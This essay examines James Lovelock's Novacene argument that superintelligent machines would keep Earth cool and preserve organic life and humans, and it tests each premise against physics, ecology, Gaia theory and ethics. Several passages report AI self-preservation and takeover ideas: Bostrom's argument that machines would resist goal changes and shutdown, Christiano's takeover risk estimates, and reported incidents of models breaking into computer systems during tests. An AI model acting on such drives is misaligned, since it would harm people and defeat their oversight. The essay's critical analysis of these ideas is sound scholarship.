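By Harry's figures, removing the atmosphere would take as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in 60 years. The atmosphere weighs about 5 × 10¹⁸ kilograms, and lifting each kilogram out of the Earth's gravity takes 63 million joules. The sea would then begin to boil into the vacuum and form a new atmosphere of steam, so the machines would have to remove the ocean too, which would take some 16,000 years of sunlight. Chivers's wider point still holds. Lovelock assumed that the machines would adapt their plans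 to the living Earth, and he never explained why they would not change the planet instead.

### Reasons to leave a working system alone

The best defence of premise 4 is that organic life already works. It repairs itself, spreads without instructions and runs on sunlight. Some form of it has survived every disaster for more than three billion years, and no artificial system has a comparable record.

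Attempts to build even a small living world have gone badly. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a 1.3-hectare glass building in Arizona with a miniature rainforest, an ocean and a farm. Within sixteen months the oxygen level had fallen from 21 to about 14 per cent. Microbes in the rich soil were using up oxygen, and the concrete walls were absorbing the carbon dioxide the microbes gave off, which plants would otherwise have turned back into oxygen. The designers had underestimated how much oxygen the microbes would use and had not foreseen the effect of the concrete, and the managers had to pump in oxygen. Machines would not need to breathe, but they might make a similar mistake about temperature.

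Artificial cooling can also fail suddenly. If a 1 per cent shade drifted out of place, the Earth would warm by a degree or two, mostly within a couple of decades. If a shade were replacing all biological cooling, its failure would immediately add 43 to 67 watts of heating per square metre, more than ten times the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. Harry describes a shade that would completely hide the swollen, dying sun. Its failure would kill everything on the Earth's surface within hours, so he proposes keeping a spare on the Moon.

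A prudent machine would therefore want both systems. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* describes his forecast as one in which machines preserve organic life and add their own geoengineering. This version of premise 4 is more plausible because organic life need not be the best means of cooling if it is well tested and takes few resources to maintain as part of a larger system.

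Living things would become less useful as insurance, though, as the machines learned how the Earth works. Lovelock expected these successors to be very good at science, so they should not stay ignorant for long. As a precaution, they would also need to keep only the species that affect the climate. A machine might keep soil microbes, plankton and a few kinds of fast-growing tree and have no use for orchids or tigers. It also could not rely on organic life for ever, since heat or lack of carbon dioxide will probably kill most plants within two billion years. Harry calculates that removing material from the sun could keep the Earth in the habitable zone for 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7. A machine that planned so far ahead would have to develop a substitute for organic life in any case.

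### Knowing about the climate and caring about it

Premise 5 combines a claim about knowledge with a claim about motives. Lovelock wrote that the machines would realise that organic life was the available means of cooling the Earth. Any intelligent being that studied the Earth would probably learn how carbon dioxide and plants affect the planet's temperature. Whether it would act on that knowledge depends on what it wants.

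AlphaZero, Lovelock's favourite machine, shows the difference between needing a condition and acting to maintain it. It needed a cool room because its chips would have failed in a hot one. But its training rewarded only winning, so nothing in the program dealt with the room's temperature, and people kept the room cool.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent machine might have the goal of protecting forests, proving theorems or counting grains of sand. Becoming more intelligent would make it better at pursuing that goal but would not change the goal.

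Bostrom also argued that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate aims. A machine whose only goal is to prove theorems must keep running to prove them, so it has a reason to preserve itself. For similar reasons, it would probably seek more resources and try to prevent anyone from changing its goal.

This partly supports Lovelock. If most goals give a machine a reason to survive, then machines would want to avoid overheating even if they did not care about nature. But by the same reasoning, they would also have a motive to take land and energy from other species, and to stop people from switching them off. Self-preservation also gives machines less reason to protect the Earth than it seems to, because a machine could protect its goal by sending a copy of itself elsewhere, and then would not need to care what happened to the Earth.

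Bostrom's claim of independence is about which goals are possible and leaves open which are likely. Developers train today's systems on human writing and then train them further to be helpful, so the systems may end up with concerns much like ours. That would be a better reason for hope than the machines' need for a cool planet, but it would come from human influence, which Lovelock thought unnecessary.

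Chivers thought Lovelock went most wrong here. In his view, Lovelock imagined machines as faster human minds, and so assumed they would care about what people care about. Chivers replied that the outcome depends on how people build AIs and what they tell them to do. He added that treating the future as inevitable, whether good or bad, means giving up responsibility for it. This is a fair criticism of a book that tells its readers not to be afraid.

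Recent evidence also suggests that a capable system can ignore damage to its surroundings when the damage has no bearing on its task. In September 2026 Anthropic reported on four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. It concluded that the models had taken harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, without any sign of goals beyond it. The incidents do not suggest that today's models are hostile or plotting to survive. But a much more intelligent machine that behaved the same way might ignore damage to the climate until the heat interfered with its work.

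The AI researcher Paul Christiano fears something worse. He helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation when he lectured in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his opening statement that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems with goals of their own would decide what happens on Earth, and that people would be as unable to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the American army. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he put the chance of this within a year at about one in ten. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano and the lectures' organiser, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, both warned about the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue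 the goals people intend, and said that time to solve it is quickly running out.

Christiano thought many people might die after a machine takeover if humans could not maintain "a habitable environment". Lovelock expected the machines to maintain one for their own sake. Both men thought machines might soon be in charge, but they disagreed about whether a planet that suited machines would also suit people. Christiano's probabilities are one expert's judgement, and nobody can reliably check them. But he treated the machines' goals as an unsolved problem, whereas Lovelock assumed they would want what any sensible being would want.

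### Many machines and one climate

Even machines that wanted a cool planet might fail to keep it cool. Lovelock usually wrote as if they would act together, but he also expected them to fill many ecological niches and compete. Competing machines might each leave the work to others, because a stable climate benefits even those that do nothing to maintain it.

Suppose ten equal groups of machines each have a forest. A group that clears its forest for solar panels gains 3 units of benefit, but the extra warming does 10 units of harm, spread equally across the ten groups. The group that cleared its forest bears only 1 unit of that harm, so it has a net gain of 2. If all ten groups clear their forests for this reason, each gains 3 and loses 10, so they are all worse off, even though none of them misunderstood the climate or wanted it to change.

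Dawkins made the same objection to Gaia when he said that a plant would not use energy to cool its competitors. Lovelock answered him with Daisyworld, where white daisies cool the planet only as a side effect of cooling themselves. Some machines might do the same. A data centre with a white roof, for example, stays cooler and reflects a little more sunlight into space. But most cooling equipment uses energy to move heat outside, which warms everything around it. Natural selection, which Lovelock told Appleyard was "the driving force" of the new age, would favour machines that cooled themselves this way unless something restrained them.

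Machines might be better than people at restraining one another. Two programs that could inspect each other's code might make promises that neither could secretly break. One machine or alliance might also become strong enough to impose a climate policy on the rest, a power Bostrom calls a singleton. Human governments restrained one another to protect the ozone layer without either advantage, though they have done much worse with carbon dioxide.

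Geoengineering would bring the opposite problem, because sulphur particles are cheap enough for one group to cool the whole Earth without asking the others. The groups might want different temperatures, and the economist Martin Weitzman pointed out that whoever wants the most cooling can then decide for everyone. A group whose computer chips ran hot in a desert might choose a climate that ruined forests elsewhere. Living things need a particular range of temperature and rainfall, and machines might cool the planet without preserving either.

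### Whether the climate needs people

Even if the machines agreed to preserve organic life, the argument still depends on premise 6, that this would include preserving humans. Lovelock told Appleyard that people would be "tolerated because of the useful things we do", and he ended his main climate argument by promising that "our species" would survive. He gave no example of anything humans do to cool the planet that machines could not do.

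Meehan Crist noticed the gap. In her review for the London Review of Books, she wrote that it was "not at all clear" that Gaia needs humans to control the climate, and wondered whether the machines might keep people out of nostalgia or a sense of humour. Her own account of the carbon cycle shows who does the work:

- Fungi on the roots of trees share nutrients with them, and this affects how much carbon dioxide the trees take up.
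- Whales feed at depth and release their waste near the surface, where it fertilises algae.
- The algae absorb carbon dioxide, and some of them sink when they die and take the carbon with them.

Humans influence the climate more than any other species, but mainly by warming it. Burning fossil fuels releases about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, more than a hundred times as much as volcanoes do. Farming takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land, much of which was once forest. Humans would therefore rank last if the machines judged each species by its effect on the temperature, as Lovelock's argument suggests they might.

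Caution would not give machines a reason to keep humans either. A machine that did not understand the living world might hesitate to remove any part of it, in case that part turned out to matter. But the living world managed without people for more than three billion years, which is strong evidence that it can do so again.

Machines that wanted to cool the Earth would not necessarily want to kill people to do it. They could supply clean energy, make food in factories and let forests grow back on the farmland. People would probably accept most of this gladly, whereas a war would burn cities and forests and put the machines' own power stations at risk. Lovelock was right that cooperation would be better than war while people could still fight back, but this reason for peace would disappear if the machines became strong enough to win with little loss.

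### Usefulness, affection and curiosity

Humans might also find work in a world of far more capable machines. Economists point out that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it does best relative to the other. But the work would have to be worth more than the food, land and energy that people use. Horses met that test until tractors and lorries replaced them, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

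Lovelock seems to have relied more on machines feeling affection for humans, whom he compared to garden plants and pets. But he admitted that keeping humans for entertainment came uncomfortably close to the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep them for energy.

His comparison with plants is less reassuring than he thought. Kew Gardens, his example of how fond people are of plants, estimated in 2020 that two-fifths of the world's plant species were at risk of extinction. The people responsible wanted the land for something else, not because they hated plants, and were content to keep a few specimens in a garden. Dogs have done much better than wild wolves, but people have bred them to suit human wishes, and some breeds struggle to breathe.

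Curiosity may be a stronger motive in beings that mainly want to understand things. Humans would be the only species known to have created another form of intelligence, and a machine that destroyed them would lose evidence that no record could replace. But it could study humans without keeping billions of them, and curiosity does not guarantee kindness, as when Lovelock froze the hamsters he was studying.

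A more hopeful argument is that people would need only a small share of the machines' resources. If the machine economy used a hundred times as much energy as humanity does now, supporting everyone at today's standard would take 1 per cent of it. Machines that cared even slightly about people might spare that much. But humans often don't give up a similarly small share for other species. In 2012 the conservation economist Donal McCarthy and colleagues estimated that protecting the most important sites for the world's wildlife would cost about 76 billion dollars a year, around a thousandth of the world's income at the time. Governments have never spent that much, although many of their citizens care about wildlife.

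Any of these motives might be enough, but none follows from the machines' need for a cool planet. Relying on them means hoping that the machines will have particular values, and Lovelock's argument from self-interest was meant to make that kind of hope unnecessary. He did not expect much affection from the machines, since he imagined that they would not be "grief-stricken by the passing of humans".

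### How long "initially" might last

In the extract published by Nautilus, Lovelock limited his reassurance with the words "initially at least", so it applies only for as long as the machines need organic life. He gave very different estimates of how long the new age would last. He told Powell that the Novacene could last a billion years or so. By Appleyard's account a year later, he expected it to last about a century, because a world of such fast-thinking beings would change so quickly.

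At first, the machines would have reason to spare people because they would need human workers and a fight would be damaging. Both reasons would weaken as the machines became self-sufficient. The need for biological cooling would then matter most, but it would protect forests and plankton much better than it would protect people. The machines could also work on a replacement for that cooling from the start. Thinking 10,000 times as fast as humans, they would have the equivalent of a million years to find one in a single century.

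## Would a planet run by machines still be Gaia?

If machines found a substitute for the cooling that living things provide, they would still regulate the Earth's temperature after the last forest had gone. Premise 7 is that the system they maintained would still be Gaia. Lovelock needed this premise because he judged the future by whether Gaia survives, and by that standard, a world of machines is good only if Gaia survives in it.

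### Two statements from 2019

Lovelock expected electronic life to begin as a second biosphere beside the organic one. Premise 7 is easy to accept for that stage. Forests, plankton and soil microbes would still be active, and the machines would join a system that has gained new parts before, such as land plants.

The question is harder to answer for the later stage. In the Nautilus extract, Lovelock wrote that the Novacene will end nearly four billion years of biological life. He hoped that people and "the wet chemical life of Gaia" could at least enjoy a peaceful retirement first. Powell quotes him as writing, "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die." The word "organic" implies that an inorganic Gaia would live on.

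But in the same year he told BBC Science Focus that if the living part of Gaia dies, "then so does the whole darned system", and the Earth becomes a dead rocky planet like its neighbours.

These statements are compatible only if the machines count as the living part of Gaia. Lovelock thought they did, since he called them a new kingdom of life. Whether he was right depends on what kind of system Gaia is, and he and Lynn Margulis came to describe it differently.

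### Control and self-production

Lovelock took his description of Gaia from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. As Meehan Crist explains in the London Review of Books, a cybernetic system, such as a cat or a thermostat, has a representation of its present state, another of its goal, and a means of moving from one to the other. Lovelock's Gaia has no stored goal, because the flowers in Daisyworld regulate their planet without one, but he still emphasized what a system does more than what it is made of. A thermostat with a new sensor is still the same thermostat if it switches the heater on at the same temperature. By this reasoning, Gaia could continue if mirrors did the work of plankton.

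Margulis preferred to call Gaia autopoietic, which means self-making. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term in the 1970s to distinguish living things from machines. *Intelligence as a planetary scale process* (Frank, Grinspoon and Walker, 2022) defines an autopoietic system as a network of processes that depend on one another for their own production.

A bacterium is the simplest example. Some of its enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, turn food into the fatty molecules of its membrane. The membrane lets food in and stops the enzymes from drifting away. Other enzymes copy the cell's DNA, and the cell uses the instructions in the DNA to make more enzymes. Each part exists because the others do. The cell remains the same cell even as it replaces its molecules. If this activity stops for good, the membrane breaks down and nothing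 is left that could rebuild it.

Maturana and Varela called systems that do not produce themselves allopoietic, or "other-producing". A thermostat controls a temperature but does not make its own switch, and a car factory makes cars but not car factories. Clarke, in *Gaia as cyborg*, explains that such systems rely on an outside agency to keep them in existence.

Margulis applied the idea to the whole planet in "Gaia and the Evolution of Machines" (Whole Earth Review, 1987), an essay she wrote with her son, the writer Dorion Sagan. They described all living systems, from bacteria to Gaia, as autopoietic, and argued that this is a better mark of life than reproduction, because a woman who cannot have children is still alive. They also argued that composition is a poor guide to life, since a man and his recent corpse have almost the same composition and differ in their organisation. Steady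 temperature is no better, since a refrigerated corpse may have a steadier temperature than a living person.

The description fits Gaia less well than it fits a cell. A bacterium makes its own membrane, but gravity holds the Earth's atmosphere in place and would do so even without life. The ozone layer is the nearest thing to a membrane that life has made for the planet. It forms from the oxygen that plants and algae release, and it blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Gaia's parts fit the description better, because forests, microbes and plankton continually produce their own replacements, largely from materials that other organisms have used.

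### Clarke's objection

Bruce Clarke, a scholar of literature and science at Texas Tech University who edited Lovelock's correspondence with Margulis, thinks that *Novacene* gives up this idea of Gaia altogether. He argued this in a 2020 essay. In his summary of the essay, *Lynn Margulis, Autopoietic Gaia, and the Novacene* (Gaian Systems), he writes that Lovelock "ultimately abandons the biotic constituents of the Gaian system", meaning its living parts, and with them whatever still connected his Gaia with Margulis's.

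In a sentence that Crist quotes, Clarke also objects that Lovelock treated information as a substance, on a par with energy and matter, when it is really a pattern. This matters for premise 7. If information were a substance, Gaia might pass from cells to circuits unchanged. But a pattern exists only in whatever carries it, and a copy in silicon may lack much of what the original could do.

The idea that Gaia is partly a machine is older than *Novacene*. The historian of science Donna Haraway wrote in 1995 that Lovelock's Earth was a cyborg, because his theory blurred the boundaries between geology, life and technology. Clarke replies that calling Gaia autopoietic is meant to keep the three distinct, so that one can study how they work together. His reply also applies to Lovelock, whose description of the machines as "biological entities" makes it harder to ask whether they could do everything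 that organisms do.

Clarke is right that a Gaia with no organisms is not what Margulis meant. She described Gaia as something that emerges when organisms interact with one another, the planet and the sun. But autopoiesis excludes Lovelock's machines less firmly than it excludes a thermostat. Lovelock defined them as self-sufficient, and if they mined their own materials, repaired themselves and built the next generation, they would be producing their own parts.

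Today's technology is far from autonomous. A related article on Gaian Systems criticises the geologist Peter Haff, who treats the world's technology as a single system that maintains its own structure. It argues that Haff never shows that this system has the closed circle of production that would make it autonomous, so people remain responsible for how it develops. This objection is sound while people still run the mines and chip factories, but it would fail if premise 1 came true.

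### Machines as organs of the biosphere

In the 1987 essay, Margulis and Sagan counted machines among the components of Gaia's regulatory system, along with more than ten million species. They argued that machines already reproduce, mutate and evolve, although machines are not autopoietic by themselves. Viruses and beehives are similar, because a virus needs a cell to copy it and a hive needs bees to build it.

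Margulis and Sagan gave tractors as one example. Tractors help grow food for people, some of whom design, build and sell more tractors. Margulis and Sagan therefore compared machines to organelles, the small working parts inside a cell, and a technological society to the cell.

Their best example was the Viking spacecraft that landed on Mars in 1976. As long as a lander could exchange signals with the Earth, it was part of the autopoietic system that had made it. Without that link it became a kind of fossil. Controllers lost contact with the last working lander in 1982 after sending it a faulty command, and nothing on Mars could correct the mistake.

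Much of the essay anticipates *Novacene*. Margulis and Sagan noted that machines change faster than animals and survive in harsher places, and wrote that in the long run people "may be less important than our machines". In their view, if people avoided nuclear war and spread into space with their machines, that would be a victory for the biosphere but not necessarily for humanity. They expected humans to oversee a transition from an organic biosphere to one that depends on technology.

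In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler joked that machines would depend on people and so treat them kindly, as people are kind to their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep. He added that people's meat-eating had made the lower animals happier on the whole. In Whole Earth Review, Margulis and Sagan hoped that his satire would not turn out to be a plain description of the future. Lovelock later made a very similar argument, using the comparison with pets to reassure his readers.

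Margulis and Sagan differ from Lovelock mainly in setting a condition: they thought that machines had a brighter future than people "provided they can remain part of the autopoietic biosphere". Machines would join Gaia and might come to dominate it. The essay does not describe them carrying on after everything else has died, but it does not rule this out, because Margulis and Sagan held that autopoiesis depends on how a thing is organised, not on what it is made of. Margulis's view therefore gives Clarke good grounds to object to the loss of living things, but no grounds to say that a machine could never be alive.

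### Nurses of an old planet

Even if an inorganic Gaia is possible, someone would have to look after it, and Lovelock once considered that a dreadful job. In *The Earth as a Living Organism*, he feared that people would become "the physicians and nurses of a geriatric planet", constantly seeking new technologies to keep it fit for them. He considered this in some ways the worst fate for humanity, because people would have to work to provide what Gaia had until recently provided without their help.

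In the 2006 article, Lovelock went further and called such work slavery. He allowed that dialysis helps people with failing kidneys, but said it is no replacement for healthy ones. In *Novacene*, he gave the same work to machines.

One of Lovelock's objections in 2006 was that people would soon find running the planet impossible. That objection might not apply to machines that understood the climate far better than people do.

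Machines that had replaced organic life would have less work to do, but they would still have to remove carbon dioxide for as long as they wanted a cool planet. Unlike a thermostat, Lovelock's machines would have purposes of their own, so if unending maintenance would enslave people, it might burden the machines too.

People would also depend on the machines, however capable the machines were. A dialysis patient may never touch the machine's controls but still has to return to it several times a week. People on an Earth cooled by machines would likewise do none of the work but be unable to manage without it. The better the machines became at replacing living things, the less people would have to fall back on if the machines failed or lost interest.

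Lovelock had a partial answer. He told Appleyard that keeping the Earth cool would delay the day when the sun becomes too hot but could not prevent it. He had already called the planet "geriatric" in a 1988 article, and an old planet, like an old patient, eventually needs care. In the early Novacene, the machines would also support forests and plankton rather than replace them.

This answer does not cover the later stage. In 1988 and 2006 Lovelock blamed people for damaging a system that had worked without their help and then having to do its work themselves. Machines would be repeating that mistake, though more skilfully, if they let organic life die because they no longer needed it.

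### Intelligence without replacement

Other writers have proposed adding intelligence to Gaia while keeping its living parts. In *Gaia 2.0* (2018), Timothy Lenton and Bruno Latour use that name for an Earth on which people deliberately regulate their effect on the planet. Lenton is the Earth system scientist who helped develop the idea of sequential selection, and Latour was a French philosopher. They accept that this would be a fundamentally new state of Gaia, which had until now worked without foresight.

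Lenton and Latour model the new state on the old one. Organisms have used the same limited stock of materials again and again, with sunlight as the source of energy. Industry extracts fossil fuels and phosphate much faster than they would naturally reach the surface, and then dumps the waste. Lenton and Latour conclude that engineers should learn to recycle as well as Gaia does. People would mainly correct their own technology and leave organisms to do most of the planet's work, so Lovelock's complaint about slavery has less force against this proposal.

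They also want control to remain shared among many people. Following the philosopher John Dewey, they argue that nobody can know the best policy in advance, but that societies can get better at detecting mistakes and faster at correcting them. This requires many kinds of sensors, as well as scientists, citizens, activists and politicians who act on the results. They admit that powerful people often ignore such information. A thermostat for the planet would also produce very different results depending on whether the UN's climate panel, Vladimir Putin, the Californian legislature or Donald Trump controlled it.

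One of their points helps Lovelock. The main jobs in the microbial networks that recycle materials have continued even as the species doing them changed. So Gaia has remained Gaia while many of its parts were replaced. But the replacements were always organisms, and usually several species could do each job.

Frank, Grinspoon and Walker describe something similar as planetary intelligence, by which they mean collective knowledge that operates on the scale of a planet and is part of how the planet works. They give the agreement to protect the ozone layer as an early sign of it. In their scheme, an inhabited planet can pass through four stages:

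- an immature biosphere, in which life has little influence on the rest of the planet
- a mature biosphere, in which life and the planet strongly affect each other and may become more stable
- an immature technosphere, in which technology changes the planet without regard to the effects on the civilisation that uses it
- a mature technosphere, in which a civilisation has deliberately adjusted its technology to keep itself and the biosphere stable and productive.

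The Earth is now an immature technosphere, a stage that Frank and colleagues rank below a mature biosphere in planetary intelligence because a planet at that stage is less able to maintain itself. They suggest that artificial intelligence might help carry information about the planet back to the people who affect it. One of them, the astrobiologist David Grinspoon, was more cautious about Lovelock's forecast. He told Powell that nobody knows how artificial intelligence will develop, because nobody knows how brains work or what consciousness is.

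Neither paper proves that organisms are indispensable. Lenton and Latour start from the aim that all life should flourish, and Frank and colleagues include a biosphere in their definition of a mature planet. But both papers make Lovelock's later stage look like a choice, since a planet could gain intelligent regulation and keep its forests.

### An Earth at 15°C with no organisms

Suppose that machines keep the Earth at 15°C, roughly its present average, after every organism has died. They block some of the sunlight with a shade in space and capture the carbon dioxide that volcanoes release.

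If Gaia is whatever controls the Earth's temperature, it would survive on a planet run by machines. But that definition would also make a refrigerated warehouse a small Gaia, and living things do more than control temperature. Lenton and Latour think Gaia's control of the climate is probably fairly crude compared with its recycling. The machines would take over climate control but end the recycling, which organisms do better.

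The planet also fails the definition of Gaia that Lovelock adopted in 1992, in which the whole system regulates itself at a state comfortable for the organisms. With no organisms left, 15°C is an arbitrary target, and the machines could equally choose 5°C. They also have to plan how to maintain the temperature they choose, although Lovelock had worked for years to show that Gaia needs no foresight or planning.

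Lovelock proposed looking for life on Mars by checking whether its air was far from chemical equilibrium. On an Earth with machines but no organisms, most of the methane in the air would disappear within a few decades. Oxygen would last for several million years before rocks and volcanic gases used it up. The air would then be close to equilibrium, and a distant astronomer using Lovelock's test would probably conclude that the planet was dead, unless the machines' factories released some gas that revealed their presence.

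Whether a planet run by machines passes the test of autopoiesis depends on how the machines maintain themselves. If they are one automatic system with a large store of spare parts, the planet is like the Viking lander and will run only until something breaks that it cannot replace. If they form a whole economy that mines, manufactures, recycles and builds its own successors, they meet the standard that Margulis and Sagan set in 1987. Such a planet might fairly be called alive, and perhaps a new kind of Gaia.

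Even if a planet run by machines were a Gaia, it would not be the present one. A thing can replace all its parts and remain the same, as a cell does, if the old parts keep producing the new. Life on Earth has done this for more than three billion years. Nearly all the species that ever existed are extinct, but every organism alive today descends from earlier cells in an unbroken line. Machines are built by living things, as honeycomb is built by bees, but they do not descend from cells, so the line would end with the last organism.

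A defender of Lovelock could answer that the change would be gradual. If solar panels replaced one forest at a time over thousands of years, there would be no moment at which Gaia died. But if someone fells a wood one tree at a time and builds a town in its place, the wood is gone even though there was no exact moment when it ended. The machine planet would likewise be Gaia's descendant rather than Gaia itself. Premise 7 is true while the machines keep organic life going, but Lovelock himself forecasts that they will eventually stop.

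## Why Lovelock thought succession would be good

Premise 8 is that the survival of Gaia and the growth of understanding matter more than human primacy, so people should welcome the machines that replace them. This is a claim about values, so evidence about weathering or computer chips cannot settle it. Lovelock gave several reasons for it, most in a sentence or two, and some of them conflict.

### Inevitable, harmless and welcome

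Lovelock claimed that succession will happen, that people need not fear it, and that they should be glad of it. These claims are easy to confuse. In the Nautilus extract, he opens with the end of humanity's reign, immediately tells readers not to be afraid, and concludes with reasons for pride.

Something isn't good just because it is inevitable, as anyone who has lost a parent knows, or because it is harmless. Languages often die without violence because parents raise their children in a more useful one, but the last speakers may have reason to grieve even if they are safe.

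Lovelock's assurance that people would be safe was also conditional. In the same extract he wrote that, if Gaia were not so dominant, the machines "would in no time be our masters". People's safety would therefore depend on the machines' need for a cool planet, which is weak protection. The philosopher Roman Krzanowski (2021), in a review essay on *Novacene*, reads Lovelock as predicting that machines will "eventually dominate and rule the Earth".

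Russell Warfield was more sympathetic in his review for Resurgence. He found it strangely comforting to think of humans as a link in the chain of life, and asked whether this wasn't better than extinction. It surely is, but the comparison leaves out a third possibility, in which people keep very capable machines under their control.

Premise 8 is most persuasive if primacy means only being the cleverest. Most people already live among cleverer people, and it does them little harm. Losing control of their own affairs would be much worse. Lovelock accepted that loss almost in passing when he advised people to think of themselves as dogs.

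### Gaia before any species

Lovelock predicted that Gaia's survival would come before the selfish needs of any species, and he clearly approved of this. Springer Nature Communities also quotes his view that people must change their way of thinking "for her sake".

Gaia might matter because everything alive depends on it. That is a good reason to put the health of the planet before the convenience of one species, but it makes Gaia valuable the way a home is, because of those who live there.

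Alternatively, Gaia might matter in itself. The American ecologist Aldo Leopold came close to this view in 1949, when he wrote that an act is right if it tends to preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the living community. The philosopher Tom Regan called such views "environmental fascism", because they seem to let people sacrifice individuals for the good of the whole. Leopold's defenders reply that duties to the living community add to our duties to one another without cancelling them. Lovelock could have said the same, but then Gaia's survival would not automatically outrank human needs.

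Lovelock's principle against putting selfish needs first also counts against his own forecast, because it applies to machines as well as people. Machines that let organic life die for their own convenience would violate it. Lovelock could avoid this conclusion only if the planet they left behind was still Gaia, but an Earth without organisms would at best be Gaia's descendant.

### Knowledge without awareness

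Lovelock valued understanding almost as highly as Gaia. In a passage that Warfield quotes, he wrote that 300,000 years ago the Earth, alone in the cosmos, "attained the capacity to know itself", and that humans are about to pass this gift on to machines. He thought the cosmos would gain from the exchange because the machines would understand far more than people do.

Tom Chivers pointed out in UnHerd that very capable machines might not be conscious. They could settle the galaxy and answer every scientific question without anyone to notice or care. "None of it would matter," he wrote, borrowing Nick Bostrom's image of a Disneyland with no children.

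The theologian Marius Dorobantu (2021) identifies the same problem in *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us*. He calls Lovelock's view the "midwife proposal" because it gives humans the job of delivering a higher intelligence. He thinks it makes sense only if the machines have experiences of their own, which Lovelock assumed without argument. Lovelock's 1979 definition of intelligence makes this assumption harder to justify. Even a thermostat meets that definition, so machines could become far more intelligent in his sense without being aware of anything.

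Lovelock's defenders can reply that nobody has shown that machine consciousness is impossible. If awareness depends on what brain cells do and not on what they are made of, circuits that did the same things might have it too. There is no agreed test for consciousness, so nobody can know whether Dorobantu is right that AI has made "zero progress" towards it. A machine's descriptions of feelings are poor evidence, because it learned to produce them from human writing.

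Even if the machines were conscious, people might understand less than before. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science, because the systems that run the world will be too complicated. This could still be progress if only the total amount of understanding counts. But if understanding is good mainly for those who have it, people would have lost something that the machines' knowledge could not replace.

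### The anthropic principle

Lovelock also suggested that the universe might exist for the sake of intelligence. He took the idea from *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), by the cosmologist John Barrow and the physicist Frank Tipler. Anthropic principles connect the nature of the universe with the fact that somebody is there to observe it. Three of them matter here:

- **The weak principle** is that observers can only find themselves in conditions that allow observers to exist.
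- **The strong principle** is that the universe must have properties that allow life to develop at some stage.
- **The final principle** is that intelligent information processing must arise in the universe and, once it has arisen, will never die out.

The weak anthropic principle is sound and involves no purpose. In 1961 the physicist Robert Dicke used this kind of reasoning to explain why people find the universe to be billions of years old. Their bodies contain carbon, which stars take billions of years to make and scatter, and in a far older universe most stars like the sun would have burned out. Andrew Watson's point about the Earth's long record of habitability relies on the same kind of reasoning.

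Lovelock's argument needed one of the bolder versions of the anthropic principle. Skelton, a Methodist reviewer of *Novacene*, thinks the final principle influenced Lovelock most (*Book Review*). Barrow and Tipler warned that both the strong and final principles were speculative, and Lovelock wrote only that humans have a part in a larger process "if" the two men are right.

The speculation responds to a real puzzle. Slight changes to some constants of nature would have left the universe without stars or chemistry. One explanation is that the universe may have a purpose. Another is that there may be many universes with different constants, and observers exist only in the few that suit them. The second explanation requires only the weak anthropic principle.

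Even if the universe exists to produce intelligent life, it has already done so, and this implies nothing about whether humans should be replaced. The final anthropic principle adds that intelligence must last for ever. But if that is a law of nature, it will hold whatever people decide, so it gives them no reason to prefer one decision to another.

Dorobantu asks why filling the universe with intelligence should be worth doing. Someone is not obliged to fulfil a purpose merely because it explains why they exist. A couple may have a child so that somebody will run the farm, but the child is not obliged to run it.

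Dorobantu's own answer is Christian. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin also believed that evolution becomes conscious of itself in humans. But in Christian thought, Dorobantu explains, the purpose of this awakening is a loving relationship between people and God. Humans are already capable of that relationship, so despite their limits they are "in a way enough", and the universe does not need a cleverer species to complete it. Readers who do not believe in God have no reason to accept this answer, but they may still want to know what the machines' knowledge would be for, which Lovelock did not say.

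### Fermi's question

Lovelock thought so much depended on humanity because he believed it was alone. In the Nautilus extract, he recounts how the physicist Enrico Fermi, discussing UFOs with colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950, asked, "Where are they?" The galaxy is old enough for a spacefaring civilisation to have crossed it, so Lovelock argued that astronomers would already have noticed the machines of any earlier species.

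Lovelock gave no figures, but in 1980 Tipler had calculated that probes able to copy themselves at each star could explore the whole galaxy within about 300 million years, a small fraction of its age. This supports Lovelock if at least one civilisation would have wanted to send such probes. The astronomical evidence is limited. In 2015 a team that examined 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation was obviously using most of the starlight, but could not have detected one using much less.

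Stronger support comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, which Dorobantu cites. In their simple example, the chance of a star producing a civilisation is the product of nine unknown factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Taking the average, 0.1, for every factor gives one civilisation for every billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion. But several factors might be far below average at once. When the researchers allowed for this, the galaxy was empty about 21 per cent of the time. With more realistic ranges, they put the chance that humans are alone in the observable universe at 39–85 per cent.

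Lovelock may well have been right that humans are alone, but this fits badly with the idea that the universe aims at intelligence. Chivers quotes him as calling our existence "a freakish one-off". Dorobantu asks how one case in such an immense universe could be typical of anything. A defender might answer that one success is enough, just as only one acorn among thousands grows into an oak. But people know what acorns do from seeing many oaks, whereas they have only one example of an intelligent species.

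If humans are the only beings who understand the universe, they have a stronger reason to be cautious than to hand over to machines. If they gave way to machines that turned out to understand nothing, no one would be left to correct the mistake. In the extract in *James Lovelock at 100*, Lovelock wrote that the "fate of the knowing cosmos" depends on how people respond to this moment.

### Turning matter into information

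In the same extract Lovelock called the conversion of "all matter and radiation into information" the prime objective of the cosmos. Bruce Clarke had objected that this mistakes a pattern for a substance, and Dorobantu agrees. Matter can turn into energy, as Einstein's E = mc² describes, but there is no equation for how much information a kilogram of rock would turn into. People store information by arranging matter, such as ink on a page, and the matter is still there afterwards.

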